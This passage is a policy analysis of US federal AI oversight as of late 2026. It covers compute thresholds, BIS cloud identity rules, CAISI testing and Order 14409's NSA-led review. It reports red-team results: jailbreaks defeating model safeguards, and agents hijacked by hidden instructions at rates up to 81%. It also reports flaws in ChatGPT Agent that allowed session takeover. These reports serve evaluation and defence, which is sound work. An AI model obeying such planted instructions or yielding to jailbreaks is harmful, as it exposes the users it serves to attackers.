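Critics also attacked the thresholds. Sara Hooker, then head of AI company Cohere's research arm, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing. Better data and methods let small models outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, or improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer during use. BIS's definition of training would have covered fine-tuning but not computation during use.

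In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities, and a threshold spares small developers. Regulators can then use other evidence to decide what precautions a model needs. BIS proposed a similar use for its threshold, since crossing it would have led only to questions.

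That is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm would mean only some paperwork for a large company. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because their developers would never receive the questions. Biden's order required the secretary to update the technical conditions, but regulators can only base updates on what they already know.

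### The cloud proposal

A hacker abroad can rent an American server over the internet, use it for an attack and abandon it within hours. Trump signed Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, directing Commerce to propose a know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out computing power and storage, a business known as Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS). Commerce asked for preliminary comments that September but had not proposed a rule when Biden added provisions on foreign resellers and AI training in 2023.

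BIS published a proposal covering all of this on 29 January 2024. Cloud providers would have needed a written program for identifying customers, which they would have had to certify to Commerce every year. They would have had to find out whether each account holder or beneficial owner was foreign and, if so, collect and verify details such as name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.

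American providers would also have had to make sure that each foreign reseller of their services ran an identification program, give Commerce a copy of the program on request, and end the relationship with any reseller that failed to comply.

Cloud providers would have had to report to Commerce, generally within 15 days, when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or countries.

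Cloud companies objected to the cost, the broad definition of IaaS, and having to police resellers they did not control. They warned that foreign customers would move to competitors elsewhere and that criminals would use stolen identities or shell companies. BIS partly addressed the cost objection by proposing to exempt providers with approved programs for deterring abuse. Identity checks would make repeated sign-ups harder and leave investigators a record, though they would not stop a determined spy.

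Privacy advocates made a stronger objection that checks on foreign customers would also have taken some anonymity from Americans, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. Journalists and dissidents who rent servers while living under repressive governments would have faced greater harm if someone stole the records. Requiring providers to report only very large training runs would have raised fewer of these problems, since few customers can afford one and the provider probably knows them already.

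### The legal powers in late 2026

The DPA's information power, section 705, lapsed in 2025. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The power therefore ended on 30 September 2025 and returned on 12 November, when Trump signed an extension to 30 January 2026. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts this lapse as one of at least two in 40 years. In December 2025 Congress extended the act to September 2026.

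The power now appears to run only until 11 December 2026. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's stopgap text of 2 August, gives that date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee voted 41–0 in April for H.R. 7688, a longer renewal that would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031. The bill would also expand the act's definition of national defense to emphasize public health events, which might strengthen the case for collecting test results on biological weapons.

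While the Defense Production Act remains in force, BIS could probably send another survey without a new AI order. Obama's delegation of authority under the act still exists, and *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that Trump amended the delegation's energy provisions in September 2026. BIS had also planned to use an existing White House clearance for industrial surveys, and it would need to keep that clearance current. There is no public evidence that BIS still collects data from AI developers. Finishing the 2024 rule would take more work because BIS based it on an order that has since been revoked.

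Order 13984 also seems to remain in force, since no revocation is known. In a March 2025 letter published by the White House, Trump confirmed that the cyber emergency behind the order was still in effect, and in June he amended Order 13694 rather than ending it. But a president must renew an emergency every year, and if this one ended, Commerce would lose the basis for the cloud rule.

### Newer rules and bills

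BIS has since used export controls to regulate cloud computing. It had long held that renting out computing power is not itself an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips because of the controls could rent them in a third country. An interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 without prior public comment, addresses this gap by controlling what data centers do with the chips.

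The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so this duty does not depend on the cyber emergency.

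For the customers it covers, the rule is stricter than the 2024 proposal because it requires permission, in the form of a license, rather than a report. But it does not revive general identity checks, and there is no sign that it requires reports of foreign training runs. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as data centers in third countries. A foreign developer that rents computing power inside the United States therefore seems to remain largely outside the rule.

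For developers, the White House has preferred voluntary cooperation. Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026). But a House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, a subject BIS never listed, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

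The 10^26 threshold survives in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The act uses it to define a frontier model and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If Congress overrode California's law without creating a federal reporting duty, developers would have to tell the government less than they do now.

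## Who tests advanced AI models for Commerce now, and on what terms?

A small center at NIST tests advanced AI models for Commerce, under agreements that developers sign voluntarily. Commerce created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government has also had a second system since June 2026. In that system, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are good enough at hacking that the government should see them early. Commerce only advises on that system.

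### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's order gave NIST testing tasks but did not mention an institute. Two days after he signed it, Commerce announced one, and Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in 2024. The institute could not demand access to a model or stop a release, so it depended on developers' cooperation.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. The institute still published results for two models tested with its British counterpart. The safeguards on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed against most of the publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed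 to get around them) that the American testers tried. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best of the other models compared solved 14. These exercises help rank models, but each has a planted solution, and a real network may not have one.

In January 2025 the institute published research on AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. The best attack in an existing test worked 11% of the time against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the institute's testers devised new attacks that raised the rate to 81%. A good score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attackers who adapt.

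NIST also released Dioptra, free software for measuring how attacks degrade a model. For example, it can measure how much an image classifier's accuracy falls when someone tampers with the pictures.

The institute's main guidance was AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it issued as a draft in July 2024 and revised in a second draft in January 2025. Before training a model, developers were to estimate what it could do, partly from the abilities of similar existing models, and decide how much misuse risk they would accept. They would then protect the weights from theft, test the model, and release it only once the safeguards were adequate. After release, they would watch for misuse and disclose the steps they had taken. The second draft added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

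Comments on that draft closed in March 2025, and there is no known final version. In January 2026 the center released a draft on running automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. Developers now have newer draft federal advice on how to run a test, but for advice on when a result should stop a release, they still have only the earlier draft.

### A new name and a narrower mission

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI, saying "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never issued a binding standard.

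The center's mission changed more than that remark suggests. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for security flaws and covert foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American products. In the AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the center to evaluate the most advanced American models for national security risks, and Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

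Much of the technical work continued. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Most of these evaluations are not public.

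### Two evaluations

In September 2025 the center published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally performed better, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

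The hijacking result matters more to ordinary users, who are the victims of hijacking. The jailbreak result is less informative because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so users can remove the safeguards anyway. The center has a mandate to promote American AI, so outsiders have reason to check which models and tests it chose.

The second evaluation came from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Scale announced a research partnership with the institute in February 2025, after the revocation but before the institute was renamed. The partnership's first product was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and Scale kept them private so that models could not have learned the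 answers.

Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 models. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers had expected them to. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use.

These figures don't measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a novice. To measure that, researchers would have to compare novices who had the model with novices who had only a search engine. A model that is right half the time could also mislead a beginner who can't tell which answers are wrong.

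### A center without a permanent director

The center still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had taken over temporarily and that Commerce officials expected to name a replacement within weeks. They had not named one by early November.

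The center has stopped publishing its research, which is a bigger change for the public. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped, ABC News reports. DualChem appeared two months later, but Scale published it.

The White House is also becoming more involved in running the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In about April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts all come from unnamed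 officials.

Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the center would gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen. Regular publication would be the best protection against softened findings, because outside researchers could compare the center's results with their own.

### Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

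The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and, as appropriate, other defense officials. Commerce is not on that list, but the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency had to consult the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST, and several other officials when designing the process.

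The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under the final version, a developer could offer a week and still comply with the order.

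The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that hackers may target sensitive details about models collected in government systems. BIS had faced the same problem with its proposed reports.

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including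 which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

This secrecy is a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, who need to know the rules before release because they cannot recall a model afterwards.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu also criticizes the system because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, because no such criteria exist now. The assessment would add a step to a short review, though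 Liu argues that this is manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and suitable staff. The proposal would also give Commerce a public role in the system.

### The September order and accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the "super intelligence" order and joined leaders of six technology companies in a safety accord. *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) sets out the main terms of both, none of which gives Commerce a task of its own. The science adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and could consult agency heads. Until a president or Congress acts, the existing legal definition of AI applies.

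In the accord, the companies promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team to confirm that the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems.

The outside auditor is the most useful of these, if it is free to report bad news. But The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* calls the accord "morally binding" in a headline, which means that nobody can enforce it in court. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. CAISI would be an obvious candidate for the job, though it could hardly do it on its present budget.

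### How the terms have changed since 2023

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) | Accord (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory or voluntary? | Reports compulsory; access for testing voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What triggers it? | Mainly the amount of computation used in training | Score on classified tests of cyber capability | Developing frontier models |
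| Who decides? | Secretary of commerce, consulting other departments | Director of the NSA, consulting other officials | Each company, with an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What does the public see? | Thresholds and some test results, but not companies' reports | The order, but not the framework, tests or threshold | The accord's text; no known duty to publish audits |

The new trigger partly addresses the objections to compute thresholds, because it can cover a small model with dangerous hacking skills and exclude a large harmless one. But it covers only cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology and mediocre at hacking would stay below the NSA's threshold. The government would then have to rely on CAISSI's agreements or the companies' own controls. Under Biden's order, developers could calculate for themselves whether they had crossed the threshold. Now they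 have to ask the government, which can assess only the models they choose to submit.

### Is this licensing by another name?

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it creates a significant process for reviewing models before release.

A developer may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the government. It may want federal contracts or a say in which partners get its model first, and it knows officials can act against it in other ways. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that, a company might well wait for the NSA's approval even though no law requires it to.

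The administration's answer is in section 3(c) of the order, which says that nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials also contrast the order with what they call Biden's top-down approach and say that Trump works "hand-in-hand with American industry". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the September event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

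On paper, the administration is right that this is not a licensing system. Section 3 contains no penalty, and a developer can release a model without showing it to anyone. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and the government may still restrict models under other laws. The system could also work like licensing in practice, depending on what happens when a developer releases a model against official advice and whether the government can ask for more than 30 days. The framework may settle both points, but few people outside the large companies have read it.

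### Commerce's other new AI tasks

In July 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. Commerce runs the program and invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, security measures and applications to sell abroad. Selected packages can get federal help, such as financing and diplomatic support.

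A December 2025 order gave Commerce until 11 March 2026 to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, especially any that require models to alter truthful output. Commerce seems to have missed that deadline. The order also required NTIA to set terms under which states with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

NIST has meanwhile begun another testing program to compare how well AI models perform, starting with models for quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).
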